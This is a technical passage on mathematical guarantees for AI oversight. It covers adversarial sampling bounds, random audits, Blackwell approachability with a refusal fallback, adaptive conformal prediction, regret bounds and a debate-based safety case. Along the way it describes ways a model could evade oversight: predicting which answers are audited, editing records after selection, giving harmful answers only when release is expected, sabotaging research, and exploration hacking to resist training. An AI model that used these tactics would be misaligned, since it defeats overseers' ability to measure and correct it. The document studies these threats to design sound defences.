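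For a family of $m$ properties, they prove that the sampler wins with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the adversary does, if the sample size is at least

$$\frac{2\,(\ln m + \ln(2/\delta))}{\epsilon^2}.$$

This formula applies to reservoir sampling, which keeps the sample at a fixed size by letting new items replace random old ones. Deciding whether to keep each item by an independent coin toss requires a sample about five times as large. With a reservoir of 10,000 answers and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.7 percentage points for one property, 4.6 points for a thousand and 5.9 points for a million. These margins are too wide to measure a failure rate near 1%. However, they apply to common properties as well as rare ones, and they grow very slowly with the number of properties.

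The formula doesn't help if the family is infinite. Suppose each answer has a severity between 0 and 1, and the auditor wants to estimate, for every threshold $b$, the share of answers with severity at most $b$. If the answers were fixed in advance, a moderate random sample would be accurate for all thresholds at once, but an adaptive opponent can make it inaccurate for at least one.

### How an opponent defeats a random sample

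In Ben-Eliezer and Yogev's attack, the adversary first submits 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, the adversary restricts all later items to the range above 0.5, and otherwise to the range below. The adversary then submits the midpoint of the new range and repeats the process. Suppose the sampler skips 0.5 and 0.25 but keeps 0.125. The next item is 0.1875, which is larger than everything in the sample and smaller than everything skipped.

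This remains true in every round, so the sample ends up containing exactly the smallest items in the stream. If the auditor sets $b$ to the largest sampled value, the whole sample is at or below $b$, but at an audit rate of 1% only about 1% of the stream is. The attack succeeds because this misleading threshold depends on the coin tosses. For a threshold picked before the stream began, the estimate is still unbiased and the earlier bound still holds.

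Ordinary learning theory does not predict this. It measures the complexity of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of items that the family can split in every possible way. A threshold can include or exclude any single number, but given two numbers, no threshold includes the larger and excludes the smaller. Thresholds therefore have a VC dimension of 1, which makes them one of the easiest families to learn from independent data.

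*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right measure of a family of properties against an adaptive opponent is its Littlestone dimension. The definition uses a tree of yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular item has the property, and the answer determines which item comes next. The family shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some property in the family gives exactly those answers. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the family shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one. Unlike in the VC dimension, the next item can depend on earlier answers, just as a model's next output can depend on earlier audits.

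On the numbers 1 to 7, the eight thresholds from 0 to 7 shatter a tree of depth 3. The first question is whether 4 is at or below the threshold. The second is about 6 if the answer is yes and about 2 if it is no, and the third identifies the threshold. Each threshold therefore gives a different path, and doubling the number of thresholds adds a level. The real line has infinitely many thresholds, so the tree can be arbitrarily deep. This is why Shao and Tao (2026), in *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma*, can cite thresholds as a family with VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension. The halving attack follows a path down this tree, and the coin tosses determine the answers.

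Alon and colleagues prove that a random sample whose size does not depend on the stream's length can estimate every property in a family at once, against any adaptive stream, if and only if the family's Littlestone dimension is finite. A family meets this condition if and only if it is online learnable. In online learning, a learner sees items one at a time and guesses a yes-or-no label for each before an adversary reveals it. The family is online learnable if, over enough rounds, the learner can always bring its average regret towards zero. Average regret is how many more mistakes per round the learner makes than the best single property in the family would have made.

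A colouring game connects the two problems. Alon and colleagues compare the sample with a second random sample of the same size, which the adversary never learns about. This reduces the problem to a game in which items arrive one by one and a coin flip colours each red or blue. The adversary sees the colours and tries to choose items so that many more of the items with some property are one colour than the other. The average imbalance it can achieve determines both the sample's error and the best online learner's regret.

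A family of Littlestone dimension $d$ needs a sample size of at most a constant times $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$. This has the same form as the classical result for independent data, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension. The theorem does not give the constant, so an auditor cannot use it to choose an exact sample size, but it does show which families are safe to estimate together. Any finite list of $m$ metrics has a Littlestone dimension of at most $\log_2 m$, so 1,000 metrics have a dimension of at most 9. Rounding severity to 100 levels reduces the dimension of the thresholds from infinity to 6.

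Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe their attack as "theoretical only" because it requires extremely precise numbers. The simple version halves the range in every round, so a stream of a million items needs numbers about a million binary digits long. Even their more efficient version would need numbers tens of thousands of digits long to defeat a 1% sample of that stream. A long text can carry that much information, so the precision requirement is less reassuring for language models than for sensors or network traffic. But the auditor would also have to care about a property that fine, such as whether one answer comes before another in alphabetical order, and few safety metrics depend on such properties.

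### What the audit depends on

The model must not be able to predict which answers will be audited. If the auditor scored every hundredth answer, a model that kept count could fail on the other 99% and still have a perfect audit record. Random sampling can also be predictable. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, warn that guarantees for a sampling method can fail if an adversary can infer its randomness, for example from the seed of a pseudorandom number generator. The auditor can prevent this by using fresh randomness in each round, which is safe to reveal afterwards.

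The output must also be final before the toss. If the model or the developer can edit or delete records after learning which ones the auditor wants, the audited answers are no longer a random sample of what users received. For a software agent, the record must include its actions as well as its messages, since it could write a harmless summary of a harmful action. Sending each record to an outside party before the toss would make later changes detectable.

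Finally, the scorer has to identify failures correctly. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average score assigned, which can differ from the true failure rate if the scores are wrong.

Even if all of this holds, the estimate covers only past answers, just as the earlier bounds covered only past test rounds. Continuing the audit extends the estimate to new answers, but the auditor learns of a change only after some failures have happened. If the model starts to fail on every answer, a 1% audit finds its first failure after 100 answers on average. If the model fails on one answer in 10,000, this takes a million answers on average, which include about 100 failures.

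## Steering the average into an acceptable region

Tests and audits measure a failure rate but do not lower it. If an overseer can act in every round, for example by withholding the model's answer and sending the user a refusal, the average also depends on the overseer's choices. The overseer may then be able to keep the average within limits whatever the model does. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) began the theory of when this is possible.

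### Blackwell's theorem

The theorem is about a repeated game between two players, here the overseer and the model. In each round, each player chooses an action without seeing the other's, and the two actions determine a vector of payoffs, such as scores for harm and usefulness. Either player may randomise, in which case the relevant payoff is the expected one.

The overseer also has a target set $S$ of all acceptable averages. The set must be closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). The set of averages with harm of at most 5% meets both conditions. The target is approachable if the overseer has a strategy that brings the distance between the running average and $S$ to zero, even if the model adapts to everything that has happened so far.

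If the payoff is a single number, the overseer can succeed by repeating one action. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in such a game who commits to a randomised action in advance can guarantee as good an expected payoff as one who knows the opponent's probabilities and responds to them. With several payoffs, repeating one action may not be enough, because an action that keeps one payoff acceptable can make another unacceptable. The overseer then has to switch between actions, and Blackwell's theorem gives the conditions under which switching can work.

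The condition uses halfspaces. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Write $f(a,b)$ for the payoff vector when the overseer plays $a$ and the model plays $b$. As Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, state the theorem, $S$ is approachable if and only if, for every direction $u$, the overseer has an action $a$ such that

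$$\langle u, f(a,b)\rangle \le \sup_{s\in S}\,\langle u, s\rangle \quad\text{for every action } b \text{ of the model.}$$

The inequality means that the payoff lies in the smallest halfspace facing that direction that contains all of $S$. The overseer must be able to guarantee that the payoff lies in any given one of these halfspaces in a single round, but can use different actions for different halfspaces.

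*Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent condition that is often easier to check: for every action of the model, including randomised ones, the overseer must have a response that gives a payoff in $S$. When checking this, one can assume the overseer knows the model's probabilities before choosing.

The minimax theorem links the two conditions. Measuring payoffs only along a fixed direction turns the game into one where each payoff is a single number. If the overseer has a good response to each thing the model might do, then one randomised action is good against all of them, which is the halfspace condition. Conversely, if no response to some behaviour of the model reaches $S$, the payoffs available to the overseer against that behaviour form a convex set that doesn't touch $S$. A hyperplane then separates the two sets, so the overseer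 cannot guarantee a payoff on the side containing $S$.

### Why the average gets closer

Blackwell's proof gives an explicit algorithm, which MIT's *Approachability in Two-Player Games* describes geometrically. Let $\phi_t$ be the average payoff after $t$ rounds. If $\phi_t$ lies in $S$, the overseer may play anything. If it lies outside, the overseer finds the nearest point in $S$, $\psi_t$, and draws a boundary through $\psi_t$ at right angles to the line joining it to $\phi_t$. All of $S$ is on one side of this boundary and $\phi_t$ is on the other. The overseer then plays an action that guarantees a payoff on the same side as $S$. The halfspace condition ensures that such an action exists.

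This step doesn't always reduce the distance, since the new payoff $f_{t+1}$ may be far off to the side. To see why the average still gets closer in the long run, let $\rho_t$ be the distance from $\phi_t$ to $S$. The new average is $\phi_{t+1} = (t\phi_t + f_{t+1})/(t+1)$, and its distance from $S$ is no greater than its distance from $\psi_t$. Expanding the square gives

$$(t+1)^2\rho_{t+1}^2 \le t^2\rho_t^2 + \|f_{t+1}-\psi_t\|^2 + 2t\,\langle \phi_t-\psi_t,\; f_{t+1}-\psi_t\rangle .$$

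The last term is zero or negative because $\phi_t$ and $f_{t+1}$ are on opposite sides of the boundary (or $f_{t+1}$ is on it). If all payoffs and all of $S$ lie within a distance $L$ of the origin, the middle term is at most $4L^2$. So $t^2\rho_t^2$ grows by at most $4L^2$ per round, which means that $T^2\rho_T^2 \le 4L^2T$ and

$$\rho_T \le \frac{2L}{\sqrt T}.$$

Someone who takes $T$ steps, each at right angles to the line back to the start, ends up $\sqrt T$ steps away, compared with $T$ steps away if every step goes in the same direction. The overseer prevents the second case by choosing actions so that no step points further away from the target.

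With $L = 1$, the distance is at most 6.3 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 2 points after 10,000. If the overseer randomises, the actual average also differs by chance from the average of the expected payoffs. *Approachability in Unknown Games* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2016) bounds this difference by applying the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to each coordinate separately.

### An overseer with a safe fallback

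An evaluator who only picks tests cannot force a low failure rate this way. The evaluator's action is the test, and the model's action is the answer. If a model fails every test, no choice of test gives a failure rate below 100%, so the response condition does not hold. If the model fails only some tests, the evaluator could lower the average by choosing easier ones, but this would not make the model less dangerous.

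An overseer who can replace the model's answer is in a stronger position. Suppose the overseer must decide, before knowing whether an answer is harmful, whether to release it or to send a safe fallback such as a fixed refusal. The payoffs for harm and usefulness are:

| | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Release | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Fallback | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the answer is harmful with probability $h$ and the overseer releases it with probability $r$, the expected payoff is $(rh,\; r(1-h))$. A 5% limit on harm is approachable because the overseer can respond to any $h$ above 5% by releasing with probability $0.05/h$, and to any lower $h$ by releasing everything.

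In this game, the overseer can enforce the limit with a simpler rule than Blackwell's algorithm. Before each round, the overseer supposes that the next answer will be harmful and releases it only if the share of rounds with a released harmful answer would still be at most 5%. The overseer starts with 19 fallbacks and releases the twentieth answer. From then on, the overseer releases every answer if the model is always harmless, and one in 20 if it is always harmful. This share never exceeds 5%, and the proof needs no assumption about the model's memory, training or intentions.

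This is the best case for steering. As with a random audit, the limit applies to the answers that users receive, so it holds even if the tests are unrepresentative or the model recognizes when it is being evaluated.

But the usefulness of the limit depends on the fallback and the scorer. If the fallback is a weaker model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, no limit below 1% is approachable, because the overseer can do no better than the fallback when the main model's answers are always harmful. If the scorer misses a third of harmful answers, a measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 7.5%.

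A limit on the average also lets a model offset harmful answers with earlier harmless ones. After 10,000 harmless answers, the rule above would allow 526 harmful ones in a row. The overseer can prevent this by treating each block of 100 rounds separately and switching to the fallback once a block has had five harmful answers. At most ten could then get through in a row, five at the end of one block and five at the start of the next, though even one might be serious.

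### How much usefulness the overseer can keep

If usefulness must also average at least 50%, the region that meets both requirements is not approachable, because a model that gives only harmful answers keeps usefulness at zero whatever the overseer does.

The overseer could settle for a larger region. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz give a formula for the smallest uniform expansion that makes a target approachable. It is the distance between the target and the payoff when the overseer responds as well as possible to the model's most damaging behaviour. In the fallback game, this distance is 0.5. However, a uniform expansion relaxes the limit on harm as well as the one on usefulness. The larger region would include an average of 50% harm and 50% usefulness, which is what users would get if the overseer released every answer from a model that was harmful half the time. An overseer who cares more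 about safety would keep the 5% limit on harm and accept less usefulness instead.

*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) studies this kind of problem, in which a player wants a high average reward while keeping an average penalty within a limit. Its benchmark, the reward-in-hindsight, is the best average reward the player could have had from one fixed, possibly randomised, action that respected the limit, knowing in advance how often the opponent would choose each of its actions. In the fallback game, if a share $h$ of the model's answers is harmful, the usefulness in hindsight is $1-h$ when $h$ is at most 5%, and $0.05(1-h)/h$ when $h$ is higher.

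They show that no strategy can always match this benchmark. In their counterexample, the player chooses between two options and must keep the long-run average penalty at or below 0. The first option always earns a reward of 1, and the opponent sets its penalty to either +1 or −1. The second earns 0 or less and always has a penalty of −1. The opponent keeps the first option's penalty at +1 until the player has used that option in no more than three quarters of all rounds so far, then sets it to −1 for an equal number of rounds.

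At the end of such a cycle, the two penalties have been equally common, so in hindsight the player should have used the attractive option throughout, which would have given a reward of 1 and an average penalty of 0. But the player had to be cautious earlier because the bad rounds might have gone on forever, so the actual average reward is at most 7/8. The opponent can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

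The player can always attain the closed convex hull of the benchmark, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above it. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu prove this using Blackwell's theorem, and show that no higher curve is attainable when there is only one constraint. For the fallback game with harm limited to 5%, this gives the following long-run figures.

| Share of the model's answers that are harmful | Best usefulness in hindsight | Highest usefulness the overseer can guarantee |
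|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 98% | 89% |
| 5% | 95% | 72% |
| 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The gap is largest when 5% of the answers are harmful. A model can reach that share by giving harmful answers about 9.5% of the time in the first 52.5% of the run and none afterwards. During the first part, the overseer has to withhold almost half of the answers to stay within the limit, and most of the withheld answers are harmless. In hindsight, the overseer could have released every answer and still stayed within the limit over the full run.

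The simple rule from the previous section doesn't achieve these guarantees, because the model can predict its decisions. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever it expects the overseer to release the answer, and a harmless one otherwise. Only 5% of its answers are harmful, but users never receive a useful one. This strategy works against any overseer who enforces the limit without randomising, so guaranteeing 72% requires release decisions that the model can't predict. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) responds to the impossibility result differently, by comparing the player with a more modest benchmark.

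These figures are for the worst case, and a real model may be less hostile. In opportunistic approachability, the overseer aims for a smaller target whenever the opponent restricts its own behaviour, without knowing the restriction in advance. In the fallback game, if the probability of a harmful answer never exceeds 1/11 (about 9.1%), all of the overseer's best responses satisfy both limits, so an opportunistic strategy would achieve 5% harm and 50% usefulness together.

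The original method for steering the average into an acceptable region has a guaranteed error that shrinks very slowly when the opponent has many possible actions. Marinov and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose error after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. For opponents with very few actions, they also give an optimal algorithm whose error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$. Their learner sees the opponent's full choice after each round, which in a safety evaluation would be the model's probability of harm, but a real overseer sees only a single harmful or harmless answer.

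### A toy experiment with two floors

Besides releasing or refusing an answer, overseers may be able to choose between models, system prompts or moderation filters, and there may be no choice that is best for every goal. *Introducing PyBlackwell* (domezsolt) presents a software library that runs Blackwell's algorithm and illustrates it with a small simulated game.

In each round, the learner chooses one of three policies for an AI assistant, and the environment then chooses a benign or hard context. These choices produce a helpfulness score and a safety score, each of which must average at least 0.45. The environment always picks the context that would put the next running average furthest from this target.

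Over 20 runs, Blackwell's algorithm ended with a mean helpfulness of 0.704 and a mean safety of 0.450, within about 0.00001 of the target. For comparison, domezsolt had the learner maximise a weighted sum of the two scores, but it missed the target with all 21 weights tried. When the weight on helpfulness was 0.40 or less, the learner always picked a balanced policy, the environment always picked the hard context, and helpfulness fell to 0.30. With a higher weight, the learner always picked a fast but unsafe policy, and safety fell to 0.03. In that case the benign context did more damage than the hard one.

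With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset any loss of safety, even one that puts safety below its floor. Blackwell's algorithm instead changes the weights according to which floor the average is currently missing. Choosing policies uniformly at random and rotating through them each missed the target by about 0.22. The experiment tested no other fixed mixture, so it does not show that the learner had to change its mixture over time.

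The experiment illustrates the theorem but provides little evidence about real assistants. As domezsolt explains, it is deliberately small, its adversary looks only one step ahead, and the guarantee requires the learner to know the full payoffs. The library can certify that the average is in the target region, but not that the safety score measures safety. According to the post, steering a deployed language model this way is an untested idea. The post also warns that a controller that targets long-run averages may tolerate too many individual failures, and it recommends applying strict rules to each request when a harm is unacceptable.

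With many options, the right action can also be too hard to compute exactly. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber and Massalha, 2025) studies players who can only find actions whose loss is within some factor of the lowest possible. Such a player may be unable to approach the original target, but can approach a version scaled up by that factor, as long as all payoffs are losses and smaller losses are always acceptable. If the overseer's choices are only guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.2 of the best, a 5% limit on harm becomes a 6% limit.

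### Prediction intervals with a guaranteed error rate

Forecasters already use a method that steers an average in this way. Suppose a forecaster gives an interval for the next hour's electricity demand and wants the true value to fall outside it 5% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the interval's width from the errors of earlier forecasts. Its guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails if demand patterns change.

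Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops this assumption by adjusting the interval after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the setting in round $t$, where a higher setting gives a narrower interval. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the interval misses the true value and 0 otherwise. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t - \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

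where $\gamma$ is a small fixed step size. A miss lowers the setting and so widens the next interval, while a hit makes the next interval slightly narrower.

The long-run guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. If the setting falls to 0 or below, the forecaster announces the whole range of possible values, which cannot miss, so the setting rises again. If it reaches 1 or more, the forecaster announces an empty set, which always misses, so the setting falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds and rearranging gives

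$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

If the first setting is between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ in absolute value. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the error rate after 10,000 forecasts is within 1.01 percentage points of 5%. This holds with certainty for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary picks.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* expresses this problem as one of Blackwell's games, with one payoff for whether the interval missed and another for its length. The forecaster builds intervals from a fixed set of past errors, so only finitely many widths are possible. The outcome affects the payoffs only by determining which of those intervals contain it, so the opponent also has finitely many actions. For any probabilities over those actions, the forecaster can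 respond with the narrowest interval that misses at most 5% of the time. This satisfies the response condition, so a miss rate of at most 5% is approachable.

But intervals can meet this target without containing any information about demand. A forecaster who announced the whole range 95% of the time and the empty set 5% of the time would have an error rate of exactly 5% for any sequence. The paper's strategy adapts to how predictable the data are. If they are exchangeable, its intervals are on average about as short as those of ordinary conformal prediction. Against an adversary, it does not guarantee intervals shorter than the whole range. Like the refusal in the fallback game, the whole range prevents every error but is useless.

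The update rule above is an instance of gradient equilibrium, a framework in which a learner tries to bring the average gradient of its losses to zero. Here the gradient is the error minus the target rate, up to sign. Lee and colleagues prove that any algorithm for gradient equilibrium can also solve Blackwell's problem, and vice versa, with errors that shrink at the same rate.

### When the overseer cannot see what would have happened

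Blackwell's algorithm requires the overseer to know what each action would lead to. If the overseer withholds a written answer, the scorer can still read it and decide whether it was harmful. But if the overseer stops a software agent from changing a server's settings, no one may ever learn whether the change would have caused damage.

The simple rule that limits harm to 5% still works here, because it counts only harmful answers or actions that the overseer let through. But the overseer can no longer judge how much the fallback reduces usefulness, because a long run of blocked actions looks the same whether they were all harmful or all harmless.

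Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz consider a harder version, in which the player knows neither the payoffs of the options not taken nor the rules that generate them. The player cannot tell in advance which targets are approachable, so a natural aim is to approach the best region that would have been approachable in hindsight. They prove that this is impossible in general and propose weaker goals that are achievable.

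To estimate the missing payoffs, the overseer must try every option occasionally, so it lets each action through with at least some minimum probability. It then weights the observed payoffs as in a random audit. As in an audit, the model must not know the overseer's choice for a round before it acts.

Trying out actions can cause harm. If the overseer releases 1% of the actions of an agent that is always harmful, the resulting harm alone uses a fifth of a 5% limit. Learning that a model has improved can also take a long time. Suppose a developer repairs the agent after the overseer has cut releases to 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired agent is harmful less than 1% of the time, the overseer needs 299 releases without a failure. This takes about 30,000 rounds, and users get the fallback in 99% of them. Releasing more actions would give an answer sooner but expose users to more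 harm if the repair had not worked.

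## Retraining on observed errors

An overseer can also lower the average by scoring the model's outputs as they come in and continuing to train the model on those scores, so that errors become rarer. Users get the model's own answers rather than a fallback, but some errors reach them before training corrects the model. A guarantee therefore has to limit how many errors the model makes while it learns.

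### How a regret bound limits the average error

Regret is the gap between the losses a learner incurs and those of the best fixed alternative on the same rounds. Let $w_t$ be the model's weights in round $t$, and let $\ell_t(w)$ be the loss that a model with weights $w$ would incur in that round. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t) - \min_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w).$$

If we divide by $T$ and rearrange, we find that the learner's average loss equals the average loss of the best fixed model plus $\mathrm{Reg}_T/T$. Suppose some fixed model would have had an average loss of 0.5% over 10,000 rounds, and regret is at most 200. The learner's average loss is then at most 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%. If every fixed model would have had a high average loss, low regret does not guarantee that the learner's will be low.

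The usual way to retrain is gradient descent. After each round, the learner computes the gradient $g_t$, the direction in which changing the weights would increase that round's loss fastest, and takes a small step the other way, so that $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t$. Let $w^*$ be the best fixed weights. Expanding a square, as in the proof of Blackwell's theorem, gives

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 = \|w_t-w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\,\langle g_t,\, w_t-w^*\rangle + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

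Suppose the first weights are within a distance $D$ of $w^*$ and no gradient is longer than $G$. The squared distance starts at $D^2$ or less and can't fall below zero, so adding up all the rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g_t,\, w_t-w^*\rangle \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2T}{2} = DG\sqrt T \quad\text{for } \eta = \frac{D}{G\sqrt T}.$$

The last step needs the losses to be convex, meaning the graph of each loss lies on or above all its tangents. Then $\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^*)$ is at most $\langle g_t, w_t-w^*\rangle$, and regret is at most $DG\sqrt T$. With $DG = 2$, this is the 200 in the example. A score that jumps from 0 to 1 is not convex, so learners usually minimise a convex loss that is never smaller than the score. A bound on that loss also limits the failures.

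The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so they can change at any time. The overseer also does not have to score every output. If the overseer secretly selects each output for scoring with probability 1%, the learner can multiply the gradients from scored outputs by 100 and skip the other updates. The updates are still right on average, but the bound on expected regret becomes ten times as large.

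### Low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used this reasoning in 2021 to argue that an important part of AI safety needs no protection against unfamiliar inputs. His argument covers low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can do only a little damage, so only average performance over long periods matters. Correcting a customer's bill is usually low-stakes, but an action that lets an agent seize control of its own training is high-stakes because the overseer can no longer correct the agent afterwards.

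Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, state his condition with two quantities. The first, $\rho$, is the most that any single decision can cost. The second, $k$, is the number of decisions the model makes before retraining takes effect. With a perfect training objective, the total value over $T$ decisions would fall short of an aligned model's by an amount of order

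$$\rho k\sqrt T .$$

The setting is low-stakes if $\rho k$, the damage the model can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

Changing inputs do little harm in such a setting because the model trains on whatever users ask. An overseer who retrained the earlier example's chatbot on real conversations would not have needed to anticipate the language missing from the test pool. The chatbot would make mistakes for a while and then improve, and the regret bound would limit the total loss from those mistakes. This works only if a single model could handle both the old requests and the new ones, because the bound compares the learner with a fixed alternative.

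The loss in value from a decision includes its later consequences. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the model outputs $y$ at decision $t$ and acts as an aligned model would from then on, and let $\rho$ be the largest possible difference in $U_t$ between two outputs. If the model outputs $y_t$ where an aligned model would have output $y_t^*$, the loss is $U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)$. Since $U_t(y_t)$ assumes aligned behaviour from the next decision on, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$ in expectation. Adding up the losses therefore cancels every term except the first and last, leaving the expected shortfall from using this model instead of an aligned one from the start.

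For example, a company might use a model to answer billing queries. A bad answer costs at most $10, and the model gives 100 answers before retraining takes effect. The formula for the bound gives only an order of magnitude, so the figures below assume its unknown constant is 1.

| Answers given | Cost if every answer is as bad as possible | Bound on total cost | Bound per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
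| 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 million | $1 million | $1.00 |
| 100,000,000 | $1 billion | $10 million | $0.10 |

The bound is useless for the first 10,000 answers and becomes informative only slowly after that. Reducing the retraining delay from 100 answers to 10 lowers the bound per answer as much as giving 100 times as many answers. Over a million answers, the bound allows 100,000 errors of the worst kind, which could all occur in a row.

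For convex losses, the company could lower the regret bound by running 100 copies of the learner in rotation. Each copy would handle every hundredth answer and receive the feedback on it before its next turn. Each copy's regret grows with $\sqrt{T/k}$, so the total for all $k$ copies grows with $\sqrt{kT}$. For a million answers, this would reduce the bound from $1 million to about $100,000.

But neural networks do not have convex losses. Gradient descent can get stuck at weights where the gradient is zero even though much better weights exist, and the proof above then fails at its last step. Christiano conjectures that a similar bound holds anyway, as long as gradient descent can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one. He reasons that weaknesses in training would hold back both kinds of model, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This argument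 is heuristic, and even if it is right, the overseer still needs a training objective that rewards the right outputs.

### A safety case built on retraining

Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, use the low-stakes argument in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, and it runs for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

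Since the agent is slightly superhuman, people may be unable to tell whether its work is correct. The overseer therefore trains it through debate. One AI system defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
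2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level $\varepsilon$.
4. A system with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim uses the regret bound. During deployment, debates assess every answer and action, and the developers retrain the system every $k$ steps with the same reward. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a continuous version of their argument would limit the total loss to the order of $\rho k\sqrt T + \rho\varepsilon' T$. If every error causes the maximum loss, dividing by $\rho T$ gives a limit of about $\varepsilon' + k/\sqrt T$ on the average error rate. With $\varepsilon' = 1\%$, $k = 100$ and a constant of 1, this limit is 11% after a million decisions and 2% after 100 million. It never falls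 below 1%, because further training does not remove mistakes that the debates reward.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. They then argue that sabotaging a paper would take some minimum number of bad actions, and that the agent cannot take that many in one run. A bound on the long-run average error rate is too weak to show this, because an average of 1% over 1,000 equally long runs still allows ten runs in which every action is bad. The bound has to hold within each run. They also say their argument works only if runs cannot coordinate, which is one reason for resetting the datacentre. As a further check, they train a separate version of the model to debate the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

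Buhl and colleagues see a major gap in the first claim. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. In what is called exploration hacking, a model could avoid trying a high-reward strategy, such as pointing out a flaw it wants to hide, so that training never reinforces it. The scores would then suggest that training had converged, even though a much better strategy was available. A safety case needs a guarantee that this has not happened, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get one. One of their ideas is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that language models can be made to resist reinforcement learning in this way while still performing well on related tasks.

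Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot support a strong safety argument of this kind. Later work has mainly strengthened the second claim. Earlier forms of debate had trouble with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. To deal with them, *An alignment safety case sketch* relies on a new protocol, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets out in full. A prover breaks its claim down into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns a probability to each. An honest estimator with about as much computation as a dishonest prover can win on average, even if the prover uses obfuscated arguments. An honest prover can also win, but only by finding a stable breakdown, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities. If there is none, the protocol rejects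 a correct claim, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that, in any run of its debate protocol, the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, so training that limits regret also limits mistakes. The previous standard approach, training each debater to minimise its worst-case loss, gives no similar guarantee and can fail completely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments with AI feedback as the reward, in which debate training reduced reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in how it is scored). None of these results provides the missing guarantee about exploration.

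### What the model would have done otherwise

A proven regret bound can be misleading when the model adapts. Ordinary regret compares the overseer's choices with alternatives on the losses that actually occurred. But an adaptive model might have behaved differently if the overseer had made other choices, which would have changed the losses.

Suppose an overseer picks one of two training methods, A or B, in each round. The model behaves well in round 1. After that, its behaviour depends only on which method came first:

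| Method in round 1 | Later rounds with method A | Later rounds with method B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fails every time | Fails every time |
| B | Never fails | Never fails |

An overseer who tosses a coin to choose the first method should expect 499.5 failures in 1,000 rounds, whereas one who uses B throughout would have none. The first overseer's ordinary regret is still zero, because in every round the other method would have produced the same score.

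This is a two-action version of an example by Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. They propose measuring policy regret instead, which compares the player's loss with what the player would have lost if the opponent had responded to the alternative. Let $X_1,\dots,X_T$ be the player's actions, and let the loss $f_t$ in round $t$ depend on all actions so far. The policy regret against the best constant action is

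$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

In the example, this is 499.5.

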